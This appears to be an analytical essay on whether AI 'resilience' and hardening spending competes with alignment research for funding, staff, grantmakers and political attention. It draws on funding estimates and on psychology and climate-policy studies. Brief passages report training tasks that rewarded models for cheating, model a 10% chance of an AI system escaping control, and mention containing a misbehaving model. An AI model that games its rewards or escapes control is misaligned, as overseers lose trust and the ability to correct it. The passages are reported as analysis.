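- It puts total funding in 2025 at $0.22 billion. Manifund counted $409 million from Coefficient Giving alone and about $570 million from all 13 funders. Part of the gap is a matter of definition, since the model covers "strict" AI safety and Manifund includes governance and fieldbuilding. But the 2028 capacity is 4.2 times the 2025 figure. If capacity really does scale with past spending, starting from $570 million would raise it to $2.4 billion. With the same growth, the field could absorb all the new money by 2031, and the unspent total would be about $8 billion instead of $20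 billion.
- The OpenAI Foundation gives $3.17 billion a year to AI safety in the base case. In 2026 it announced just over $130 million for its whole resilience programme, of which AI safety is only one part. Spending would have to rise at least 24-fold in two years. At that rate it would also use up the Foundation's entire $25 billion pledge in eight years, leaving nothing for medical research.
- The Anthropic founders' pool is $78.3 billion, well below the $112 billion their pledge was worth at the IPO price. The main result also leaves out gifts from other staff and the company match, so the model may understate how much Anthropic money is available. But it has the founders giving $3.68 billion a year to AI safety from 2028, and they haven't published any such plan.
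- Annual funding makes its whole jump in a single year, 2028, and then stays almost level. The rise could well be more gradual, since staff could start giving in spring 2027 and the founders could easily take a decade.

The $20 billion estimate of the backlog is therefore probably too high, unless Anthropic's donors give much more than the model assumes. Coefficient alone expected to spend over $1 billion on AI in 2026, which is more than the model's estimate of what the whole field can absorb in 2028. Either that estimate is too low, or some of today's grants already do little good.

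### If the money comes, and if it doesn't

If the model is roughly right, an extra dollar for alignment will achieve little for several years. In 2028 the field would leave $5.92 billion unspent. A donor who moved $1 billion of that to pathogen detection and hospital backups wouldn't take anything from alignment projects that could have used it well that year. Hardening can probably absorb more money because it needs equipment and buildings as well as researchers. IFP's proposed sequencing system alone would cost up to $100 million a year.

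Alignment research would lose funding later. By 2035, the field in the model can use $14.86 billion a year, about twice the new money coming in, so it could also spend savings from earlier years. Those savings would be smaller by the $1 billion that went to hospitals in 2028. The loss matters a great deal to someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems in the late 2030s, but very little to someone who expects them by 2030.

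Some kinds of alignment money would stay scarce even during a surplus. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, doesn't accept money from AI companies or their executives. A donor with no connection to an AI company could still do a lot of good at METR while other organisations had more Anthropic money than they could spend, so giving to hardening instead could have a high opportunity cost.

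The surplus disappears if less than about 13% of the modelled money arrives in 2028, assuming the alignment field can use $0.92 billion that year. If it can use $2.4 billion, the threshold is about 35%. Founders who are slow to give and a cautious OpenAI Foundation could easily keep funding that low. Alignment would then still be short of money, and donors who had moved to hardening because they expected others to fund alignment would have left a gap.

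Charities lost money they were expecting in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with the Future Fund, which had promised grants to groups associated with effective altruism. Some recipients also had to return money. Jeff Kaufman, who directs pathogen detection at the non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that this wouldn't happen with donations from Anthropic staff, because they earned their shares legitimately. But shares can lose most of their value without fraud, and donors can change their minds.

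A funder choosing between alignment and hardening for 2028 has to judge how likely the windfall is. Suppose the next alignment dollar does 1 unit of good if the windfall doesn't arrive and 0.1 if it does, while a hardening dollar does 0.5 either way. Hardening is then the better choice if the chance of a windfall is above about 56%. A funder who believes TechCrunch's estimates might put the chance at 80% and choose hardening, while one who is wary after FTX's collapse might put it at 30% and choose alignment, even if they agreed about everything else.

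The same forecast is a reason to spend money available in 2027 on alignment. Kaufman reasoned in December 2025 that if a large sum is about to reach the charities someone supports, that person's dollars are worth more now. A 2027 grant to train alignment researchers takes effect before the surplus arrives and raises the amount the field can use when it does. If the money never comes, the field has more trained people than it can pay, which is a problem, but probably a smaller one than having too few. A five-year hardening contract signed in 2027 is riskier, because the funder can't move the money back to alignment if the founders turn out to give slowly.

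## Whether the two fields compete for people

A hardening grant can take people away from alignment research without reducing any alignment budget. Suppose the foundation with $10 million funds the pathogen network, and the network hires a machine-learning engineer away from an alignment group of eight. The group still has the money for her salary, but if it takes nine months to find someone as good, it loses her work for that time, a loss that wouldn't appear in any published budget.

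Losses like this matter most where money is a poor substitute for people. A standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, makes output proportional to *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *K* is money and *L* is the number of people. If α is 0.3 for alignment research (an assumption, but the work seems to depend more on people than on money), a field that loses 5% of its researchers loses about 3.5% of its output. It would need nearly 13% more money to make up for that. The formula also treats all researchers as equally good, so it understates how much output falls when the best ones leave.

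### Who could do either job

Staffing a hardening project, like funding one, takes resources from alignment research only if they would otherwise have gone there. A virologist who turns down a job at the pathogen network will probably work for a university or a drug company instead, so hiring her probably takes nothing from alignment research. The table gives rough judgements of where the main groups that hardening projects hire would otherwise work.

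| Group | Likely alternative | Overlap with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, ventilation engineers, public-health staff | Universities, drug companies, building firms, health services | Very low |
| Hospital IT and incident-response staff | Other IT jobs | Low |
| Security engineers who know AI systems well | AI companies, security firms, control research | Moderate to high |
| Machine-learning researchers | AI companies, universities, alignment groups | High |
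| Founders, managers and grantmakers already worried about AI | Other organisations working on AI risk | High |

The mix of staff therefore matters more than the number. A pathogen network might have 16 laboratory and public-health staff, two machine-learning engineers, a manager and a founder. If the chance that they would otherwise have worked on alignment is zero for the laboratory and public-health staff, 40% for each engineer, 30% for the manager and 50% for the founder, the network would take 1.6 people from alignment on average. A group of the same size that builds AI tools to repair software might have 14 engineers with a 30% chance each, four support staff with no chance, and a manager and founder with the same chances as the network's. It would take five people from alignment on average.

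Job advertisements are direct evidence of the overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* advertises for at least two generalists in the resilience programme, at $220,000 to $300,000 a year, to help grantees in biosecurity, cyber defence and model safety get access to AI models and computing power. Candidates need to know the AI resilience, safety and security field well, ideally with some exposure to alignment or evaluations. Anyone who fits that description could probably find work at an alignment organisation. The programme is also looking for a director of formal methods, according to the foundation's *Program Director, Formal Methods*. Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that software meets its specification, and they can help secure a power grid and contribute to some kinds of alignment research.

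But a move into a resilience programme isn't always a loss to alignment. Another advertisement, the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, is for a founding grantmaker who will fund independent evaluations, standards and foundational safety research. An alignment researcher who took this job would stop doing research but could fund much more of it than one person could do.

Zaremba's move probably took little away from alignment research. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) reports that he left frontier research in March to run the resilience programme. He had led OpenAI's early robotics work and started the teams that developed its models' personality and its reasoning models. The work on personality is close to alignment, but most of the rest made AI more capable.

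### How many people work on AI safety

Alignment research is a small field, so a fairly small number of people moving between fields could affect it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022.

These are counts of staff at organisations known for AI safety, and readers pointed out errors in both directions. The list omits many university researchers who work on safety but don't describe themselves that way. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought only about a quarter of them worked on the risks of highly advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The total is probably still too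 low. One Coefficient grantmaker, speaking personally in 2026, expected even 1,400 to be an underestimate for technical and policy work together.

The 600 also include people outside alignment and control, such as staff at firms that sell security for AI systems. A comparable count for hardening would depend almost entirely on the definition. Counting everyone who maintains a hospital's computer network would give a number much larger than the alignment field, while counting only people preparing specifically for AI-enabled attacks would give a far smaller one.

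The technical field has grown by about 21% a year, which would add about 126 people to a base of 600 in the next year. If hardening drew away 30 of them, and the same proportion of new recruits each year after that, growth would fall to 16%. After five years the field would have about 1,260 people instead of 1,560. It would still have doubled, but it would be about a fifth smaller than it would otherwise have been.

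Junior researchers are easier to replace than this calculation assumes. MATS, a research training programme, takes around 100 people at a time and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants for each intake. If a promising applicant chooses biosecurity, MATS can offer the place to someone else who may be nearly as good. MATS also reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. That figure combines safety with security, so it doesn't show how many people who trained for alignment went into hardening.

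Experienced managers are harder to find than junior staff. In a comment on his recruitment post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says his team often hires people straight out of university, but can take only so many before it needs more managers. If a hardening project recruits one of those managers, an alignment organisation may also have to turn away several juniors.

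### Whether hardening recruits new people

Supporters of hardening can reply that it mostly employs people who would never have worked on alignment. This is clearly true of most of the pathogen network's staff. Hardening may even train people whom alignment funders later hire. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists cybersecurity and national security among the backgrounds that suit AI safety grantmakers, and adds that knowledge of the biosecurity field helps.

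The reply is less convincing for generalists. 80,000 Hours focuses on AI and biosecurity and advises the same readers about both. A good organiser who reads its advice and chooses biosecurity might well have chosen AI safety if 80,000 Hours hadn't also recommended biosecurity.

Broader agendas give such people more alternatives. One proposal is that about 15% of people in effective altruism, and later 30% or more, should work mainly on causes outside its traditional ones, such as the welfare of AI systems and the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. The argument is that AI safety already has training programmes and well-paid jobs, while these newer causes have very few people. That may be a good reason to move, but the newer causes would draw on the same pool of founders and organisers. Hardening isn't one of them, since biosecurity is already a traditional cause, but a broad "resilience"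 agenda could attract generalists in the same way.

Pay limits how many technical researchers hardening charities can attract. Starting pay for technical safety research at some AI companies can reach about $1 million a year including shares, over three times the maximum the OpenAI Foundation lists for its two generalists. A hardening charity is unlikely to outbid those companies. It is more likely to hire from alignment charities and universities, which don't pay in shares either, so it may draw researchers disproportionately from independent alignment groups.

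When governments set up AI safety institutes, many of the staff came from non-profits and had gained their experience through grant-funded fellowships and research programmes, according to 80,000 Hours. These people left the non-profits but stayed in the field, so counting departures from alignment organisations would overstate the loss to alignment. It would be more informative to ask new hardening staff what other offers they had, and what they would have done if the job hadn't existed.

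### The shortage of grantmakers

AI safety has very few grantmakers, the people who decide which applicants a funder should support. In March 2026, a former Coefficient grantmaker roughly estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and similar staff are included. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it.

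Even so, the amounts per person are large. Manifund's total of about $570 million for 2025, divided among 30 to 60 people, is roughly $10 million to $19 million each, and the forecast for 2026 is $31 million to $62 million each. Coefficient's technical AI safety team had only three grant investigators in 2025 for more than $140 million of grants.

Grantmakers do much of their work before anyone applies for a grant. They look for gaps in the field, design projects to fill them and persuade suitable people to start them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other job offers. Coefficient gave them seed funding and they started a new organisation. Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient, thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower or had fewer grantmakers.

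Muehlhauser argues that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned, so a job may stay empty if a candidate turns it down. It also closed a call for proposals to give staff more time to create new projects. These claims come partly from people with an interest in the answer. Muehlhauser was recruiting, and 80,000 Hours, which makes similar claims, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. The closed call is stronger evidence, because Coefficient gave up applications it would have preferred to keep receiving.

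Suppose a grantmaker who can allocate $15 million a year moves from an AI team to a resilience team. The effect on alignment research depends on how much of that money the grantmaker would have given to it, and how much of that grantmaking colleagues can take over.

| Share that would have gone to alignment | Share that colleagues take over | Alignment grants lost that year |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | $15m |
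| Half | None | $7.5m |
| Half | One third | $5m |
| Any | All | $0 |

If the grantmaker places $15 million in resilience instead, these losses correspond to displacement shares of 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0. With the invented values used earlier, hardening passed the test when the displacement share was below 0.44, so the move would be worthwhile in the last two cases. For one of the three people on Coefficient's technical team, the sums would be about three times as large, and the first row would probably be the closest match.

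In the third row, $5 million stays in the fund and, at 5% interest, becomes $5.25 million a year later. If a new grantmaker can place it then, and a dollar spent on alignment does 20% less good after a year's delay, the $5.25 million does as much good as $4.2 million would have done on time, a loss equivalent to $0.8 million. If the shortage continues, the backlog remains and another $5 million in alignment grants goes unmade each following year. Published budgets might not show this, since the funder could still describe the unspent money as meant for AI safety.

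A commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that the shortage was so severe. He had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grantmakers investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. If he was right, Coefficient could give away $50 million with very little extra work.

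Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can have a funding gap even if Coefficient rates it highly. It may want money from other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient, or extra money may do less good there than elsewhere. Others are waiting for a grantmaker to assess them. He added that SFF mostly responds to applications, while Coefficient's new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and on creating projects. If so, moving a grantmaker to resilience does the least damage to well-known organisations, because a temporary grantmaker can fund those. It does the most damage to projects that nobody has started yet, of the kind the two lab researchers founded.

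Funders also recruit from one another. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, hired Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences. His departure may have slowed Schmidt's 2026 calls for proposals, though large calls often take months anyway. Fields besides hardening also compete for funders' staff. Observer reported that Jacob Trefethen, a former managing director at Coefficient, joined the Foundation to fund work on life sciences and curing diseases. The Foundation later advertised more than 20 roles and described its team as still small, so it may recruit more people from other funders.

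### Prizes, purchase commitments and training

Ordinary grantmaking depends more on staff than on money. To give away twice as much, a funder needs about twice as many grantmakers, unless it makes larger grants. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million in a single grant, but few organisations can use that much. 80,000 Hours thinks that even doubling annual AI safety funding from its 2026 level would require dozens of new grantmakers.

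Some people therefore want funders to pay for results instead of choosing recipients in advance. In 1996, the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams had spent more than $100 million trying to win it by 2004. A funder can also make a purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them.

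Proposals for AI safety include a prize of more than $100 million, smaller bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific results, and a commitment to buy tools for auditing AI models. Another is to offer many applicants standard terms, as the start-up investor Y Combinator does, so that staff don't have to negotiate each grant.

These methods probably suit hardening better. A funder can specify that a pathogen detector must find an unfamiliar virus within a certain time and below a certain price, then test it. Specifying what counts as an aligned AI system is much harder, because a system can learn to pass a test without having the intended goals. Funders could therefore use purchase commitments for detectors and other equipment, freeing more of their grantmakers for alignment projects.

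Prizes and purchase commitments still take staff time, because somebody has to write the rules, check the results and decide what happens if nobody succeeds. The Google Lunar X Prize, for example, expired without a winner after teams had invested more than $420 million. Prizes also draw people from other work, which is part of their purpose. If a prize is for software that repairs security flaws, some of the engineers who enter could otherwise have worked on AI control. A prize can therefore save grantmakers time while worsening the shortage of engineers.

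Training more grantmakers is slower and takes some existing grantmakers' time away from grants. Kim (2026), in *What’s wrong with grantmaking?*, describes preparing a course on AI safety grantmaking for BlueDot and recruiting current grantmakers to help develop it. Their time should be well spent if the course soon produces even a few good grantmakers.

### Anthropic's product engineers

AI companies can move staff from other work, a source of labour that most charities lack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort, begun in early April, in which Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Some researchers also moved from pretraining (the first large stage of building a model) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from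 rewards) to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions set by Anthropic before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, they contributed about 38 years of work, close to what the 40 technical safety staff whom *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* attributes to Anthropic do in a year. The engineers came from product teams, so nearly all the work this directly delayed was on new features for customers. A company can evidently expand its security work quickly without taking most of the extra staff from alignment.

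Only part of this effort counts as societal hardening, since much of it protected Anthropic's own systems. Preventing the theft of a model's weights protects the public too, but privacy work may have little to do with dangerous AI. Anthropic also blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and tightened the isolated environments in which its workloads run. Those changes could help contain a misbehaving model, so under the sorting rule they are closer to alignment and control.

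Alignment research may still have lost some staff time. Anthropic says that the effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary, but doesn't say whether this delayed any alignment projects. It was also short of people for alignment work at about the same time. By spring 2026, flaws in its training tasks were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them, and some of the tasks rewarded models for cheating. In April Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some of the 150 engineers could perhaps have helped with these repairs. They gave up product development to join the effort, but alignment may have been the best alternative use of their time.

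### How automated research changes the shortage

Automation could make alignment research less dependent on human researchers. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude developed methods for reducing alignment failures, and Anthropic called the results encouraging. But the failures were narrower than those in real products, and some of the tests were proxies for real-world behavior. Anthropic rejected a method only if it damaged one of a limited set of capabilities chosen beforehand, so an accepted method could have damaged others. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

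Skilled people would still have to choose which failures to study and check whether a fix had worked. Suppose a project now takes a researcher 100 hours, with 90 spent running experiments and 10 spent on these judgements. If AI takes over the experiments, the same researcher can oversee ten projects in those 100 hours. If that researcher then left for a hardening organisation, alignment would lose ten projects instead of one. The tenth project would probably be less valuable than the first, and the group might run out of computing power before reaching it. Still, automation could make a few experienced researchers harder to spare even while it reduces the need for junior staff.

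Grantmaking may change in a similar way. A single call can bring in 500 proposals, and AI could summarise them or check their budgets. It would help less with questions that depend on private information and trust, such as whether a founder who once treated staff badly has changed. If AI does most of the reading, a grantmaker's advantage will depend more on knowing people in the field, which usually takes years.

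Organisations could also buy more AI labour without recruiting anyone, which would make money a better substitute for people. The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resources team plans to study whether giving grantees AI resources directly is sometimes more useful than giving them cash. If it is, alignment and hardening groups may compete less for junior programmers and more for the chips that run the AI. Hardening would still need people for physical work such as collecting samples and improving ventilation, but few of them would otherwise have worked on alignment.

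## Whether resilience uses up political attention

Even if governments fully funded both fields and staffed them from separate pools, resilience could still take political attention from alignment. A discovery that could make AI systems safer does little good if the company building them ignores it, or releases a model before researchers have finished their tests. Some companies may act only if a law or a regulator forces them to. Under the sorting rule, work on such laws counts as governance, but much of the value of alignment research depends on it.

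"Political attention" can mean three different things, all of them scarce:

- Public concern is how worried voters are about AI, and which dangers they have in mind.
- Legislative time is the hours that committees and ministries can spend on AI.
- Willingness to impose costs is how ready officials are to make AI developers do something expensive, such as delaying a release.

Work on resilience could take up legislators' time while increasing their support for regulating AI. For example, a committee hearing on AI and engineered viruses takes an afternoon that could have gone to rules for testing models, but it might make members more willing to vote for such rules. A popular bill on hospital backups could pass in an hour but reduce the pressure for further regulation by letting a minister claim that the government has dealt with AI.

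Public concern also doesn't turn into political pressure by itself. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of US adults preferred developing AI safely over racing to build extremely powerful AI first. But he thinks people didn't care enough to put AI safety on the public agenda.

### The crowding-out argument

The case that resilience weakens the pressure for safer AI systems has four steps:

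1. Voters and officials have limited attention for AI.
2. Resilience is the easier request, because a pathogen detector or an offline backup restrains no developer.
3. Officials who grant it feel that they have acted on AI risk.
4. Pressure to make the AI systems themselves safer therefore falls.

Legislative time is limited, but a biosecurity bill may go to a health committee that would never have considered rules for AI models. In that case, the bill takes time from other health bills.

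Resilience is probably an easier request than regulation, but so is money for alignment research. Fox argued in March 2025 that costly safety rules had little chance while the public was largely inattentive and governments feared losing a race, so governments should fund alignment research in the meantime. He estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on it, and that spending would rise almost tenfold if 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes added 1% of their research budgets. He presented this as cheap, non-partisan and possible without much public support, which are also the political attractions of resilience. In terms of willingness to impose costs, the main contrast is therefore between restraining developers and spending public money, whether on alignment grants or pathogen detectors.

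The idea that officials relax once they have done something resembles what psychologists call single-action bias, in which people respond to a risk in one way and neglect other responses, even if the one they chose achieves little. Officials could relax just as easily after funding alignment research.

A resilience measure may also do enough good to outweigh any loss of pressure. Suppose a law on testing AI models has a 30% chance of passing, and a resilience bill that is certain to pass would lower that chance to 25%. The resilience bill is worth having if it does more than a twentieth as much good as the law would. If the legislature has time for only one of them, passing the resilience bill lowers the law's chance to zero, so the bill has to do more than 30% as much good. Someone can therefore accept all four steps and still support the resilience bill.

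### The moral-hazard version

Even if political attention were unlimited, people who see vaccine stockpiles and automated cyber defences may accept faster AI development than they otherwise would. Researchers call this risk compensation. Similarly, energy efficiency can lead people to use more energy by lowering running costs.

The earlier example of two layers of protection shows how much developers and regulators would have to relax to cancel the benefit of hardening. In that example, an AI system had a 10% chance of escaping control, and hardening cut the overall risk from 5% to 4% by lowering society's chance of failing to contain the system from 50% to 40%. If developers and regulators then relaxed enough to raise the chance of escape to 12.5%, the overall risk would return to 5%. At 15%, the overall risk would be 6%, so society would have been safer without the hardening.

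People who judge their defences accurately might reasonably accept more risk as those defences improve, because faster development may bring better medicines sooner. The danger is greater if the defences look better than they are, or if the companies that gain from speed don't bear most of the risk.

### Whether resilience brings in new allies

Supporters of resilience can reply that resilience work brings in security and health officials, who have budgets and experience planning for disasters. A health official preparing for an AI-designed virus has good reason to ask what current models can do, and may come to support compulsory testing. Nobody seems to have studied whether officials change their views in this way.

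*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It assesses which abilities a government would need in four kinds of AI crisis: biological attacks, cyber-attacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Existing institutions could provide several of these abilities for biological attacks and cyber-attacks without special preparation, but they were much less ready for the other two crises. The results are tentative, since the pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities and at most two people rated each one.

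If the pattern holds, health and security officials will get involved mostly to deal with dangers their departments already handle. No department is obviously responsible for loss of control, so their involvement might do little to address it. A resilience agenda can also focus too heavily on one kind of threat. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national emergency planning were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities towards it.

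The pilot also gives the reply some support. The most widely useful abilities involved coordination, such as mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. A ministry that practises these for an engineered virus would be somewhat better prepared for an AI system that had escaped control.

### Experiments on AI and public concern

The closest experiments on AI concern a different complaint, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except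 for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style was the same across topics.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how it affected their ratings of immediate harms.

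| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not (P = 0.051) |
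| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

These results suggest that hearing about one AI danger doesn't automatically make people care less about another. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could call all of them serious, while a legislator with limited time has to choose among them. Participants also read only about dangers and benefits, whereas a resilience campaign also offers protection, which might make people relax. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about petitions and support for AI policies, which are closer to political pressure, but the main text of their article doesn't give those results.

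*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also presents the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but describes the question as still open for funding, regulatory attention and how institutions set their agendas.

Resilience campaigns may even raise concern about AI, because they deal with concrete harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms. They tested messages on 1,063 people. The examples they emphasise are lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, rather than other concrete harms such as a hospital being unable to open its patient records. Someone worried about losing their job to AI may want retraining or unemployment benefits, neither of which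 helps alignment.

### Worry about climate change during COVID-19

The "finite pool of worry" is the idea in psychology that more worry about one threat leaves less for others. COVID-19 was a good test of this idea because it was sudden and had no obvious connection to most older threats. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked surveys, tweets and news coverage in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change didn't.

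An early version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 received more attention, terrorism received less, but unemployment and the economy received more, probably because the pandemic was causing unemployment. If so, an attack with an AI-designed virus might also increase attention to alignment, because reporters would ask how the model had helped the attacker, though they might instead write mainly about vaccines.

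The British evidence is similar. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a fairly strict lockdown. Their answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to themselves and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even in lockdown, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33% for COVID-19. But over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

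Worry about AI may be less stable than worry about climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, and they cite earlier research in which concern about it fell after the 2008 recession. Far fewer people have spent years thinking about loss of control over AI, so worry about it may be more like worry about climate change in 2008 than in 2020. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites work in which concern about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

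A loss of attention could also matter even if people stay just as worried. CU Boulder (2020) describes research in which briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth addressing. Legislators may also respond more to the news than to surveys of voters. Still, it took a pandemic to halve the share of tweets about climate change, and a bill on DNA screening or hospital backups would presumably divert much less attention.

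### Climate adaptation and support for cutting emissions

Climate policy offers a closer test of the moral-hazard argument. Some researchers feared that hearing more about adapting to climate change would make people less willing to pay for cutting emissions. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) compare this prediction with its opposite, risk salience. Under risk salience, talking about adaptation reminds people how bad the damage could be and so increases their support for cutting emissions.

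Participants in one experiment read a news article about an irrigation technology. Depending on the version, the article presented the technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or cope with drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology, but a second experiment didn't replicate this. Neither experiment found evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for cutting emissions.

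Later studies mostly agree. *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other* reports five experiments with 4,800 people in four countries, which found no evidence that adaptation weakened efforts to cut emissions and weak evidence that it strengthened them. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, told some of their 2,000 American respondents what adaptation might cost them, such as $500 a year in higher electricity bills. The Conversation reports that this modestly increased support for a higher gas tax. A resilience campaign may not have the same effect, because it may reassure people, whereas a message about costs is likely to alarm them.

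In *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) tested a more reassuring message on 513 Norwegian farmers. Some watched a 90-second video about how cover crops, planted to protect the soil, could make their farms more resilient. Others watched one about how cover crops reduce emissions, and a control group watched neither. Support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions was 75% after the resilience video, 66% after the emissions video and 54% in the control group. The difference between the two video groups wasn't statistically significant. Only 369 farmers gave complete answers on this question, and the increase came mainly from those who already favoured the agreement.

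Neither video changed the farmers' behaviour. Almost half said they intended to plant cover crops, but only 15.8% applied for the subsidy that year. Similarly, a minister could become more worried about AI after a biosecurity briefing and still avoid a fight with developers.

One series of experiments does show crowding out. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked participants whether they would introduce a carbon tax. When the tax was the only option, 70.3% said yes. Other participants could also choose to enrol households in green energy plans by default, a cheap measure that cuts emissions much less. Only 55% of this second group favoured the tax, according to Carnegie Mellon University, although they could have chosen both. Alumni of a public policy school responded the same way, and most of those with policy experience wrongly believed that the cheap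 measure would cut emissions more than the tax.

A legislature's position is closer to this experiment than to the adaptation studies, because participants considered an easy measure and a costly one together. But green energy plans and a carbon tax have the same purpose, so people could see one as a substitute for the other, whereas hospital backups and rules for AI developers have different purposes. An official who thinks of AI safety as a single problem might still treat them as substitutes, while one who sees cyber-attacks and loss of control as separate dangers has more reason to support both.

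In the testing law example, the same proportional fall would lower the chance of passing from 30% to about 23.5%. A resilience bill certain to pass would then be worth having if it did more than about 6.5% as much good as the testing law. This is only a rough guide, because support in a survey doesn't translate directly into votes.

The crowding out also disappeared when participants learned how little the cheap measure would achieve, or how the tax revenue could reduce other taxes. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they were no less likely to support the cheap measure after learning this. Campaigners for resilience could therefore probably limit any harm to alignment by being clear about what their proposals can't do, for instance by telling legislators that a pathogen detector won't make an AI system pursue the right goals.

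### The 2026 record

OpenAI asked the US Congress for both resilience and model safety measures in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*, the company endorsed three bipartisan biosecurity bills: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. It also backed a provision of the Frontier Act requiring leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators to assess their models' safety. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes the same plan as compulsory third-party review.

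The example shows that an organisation can ask for both resilience and rules on developers, even when it is a developer itself, but it doesn't prove much more. Endorsing a bill requires very little of a company, and OpenAI endorsed only one provision of the Frontier Act. It would be more informative to know which of the four its lobbyists would press for if Congress had time for only one. Whether AI companies favour resilience because it doesn't restrict their own products is a separate question.

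The moral-hazard argument predicts that stronger defences will make people more comfortable with fast AI development. This prediction doesn't fit well with what happened when OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber defence. In the same month, the heads of top US AI companies, including OpenAI, were calling for slower development. But growing alarm about AI may have caused both, and the calls might have been stronger if nobody had been building defences.

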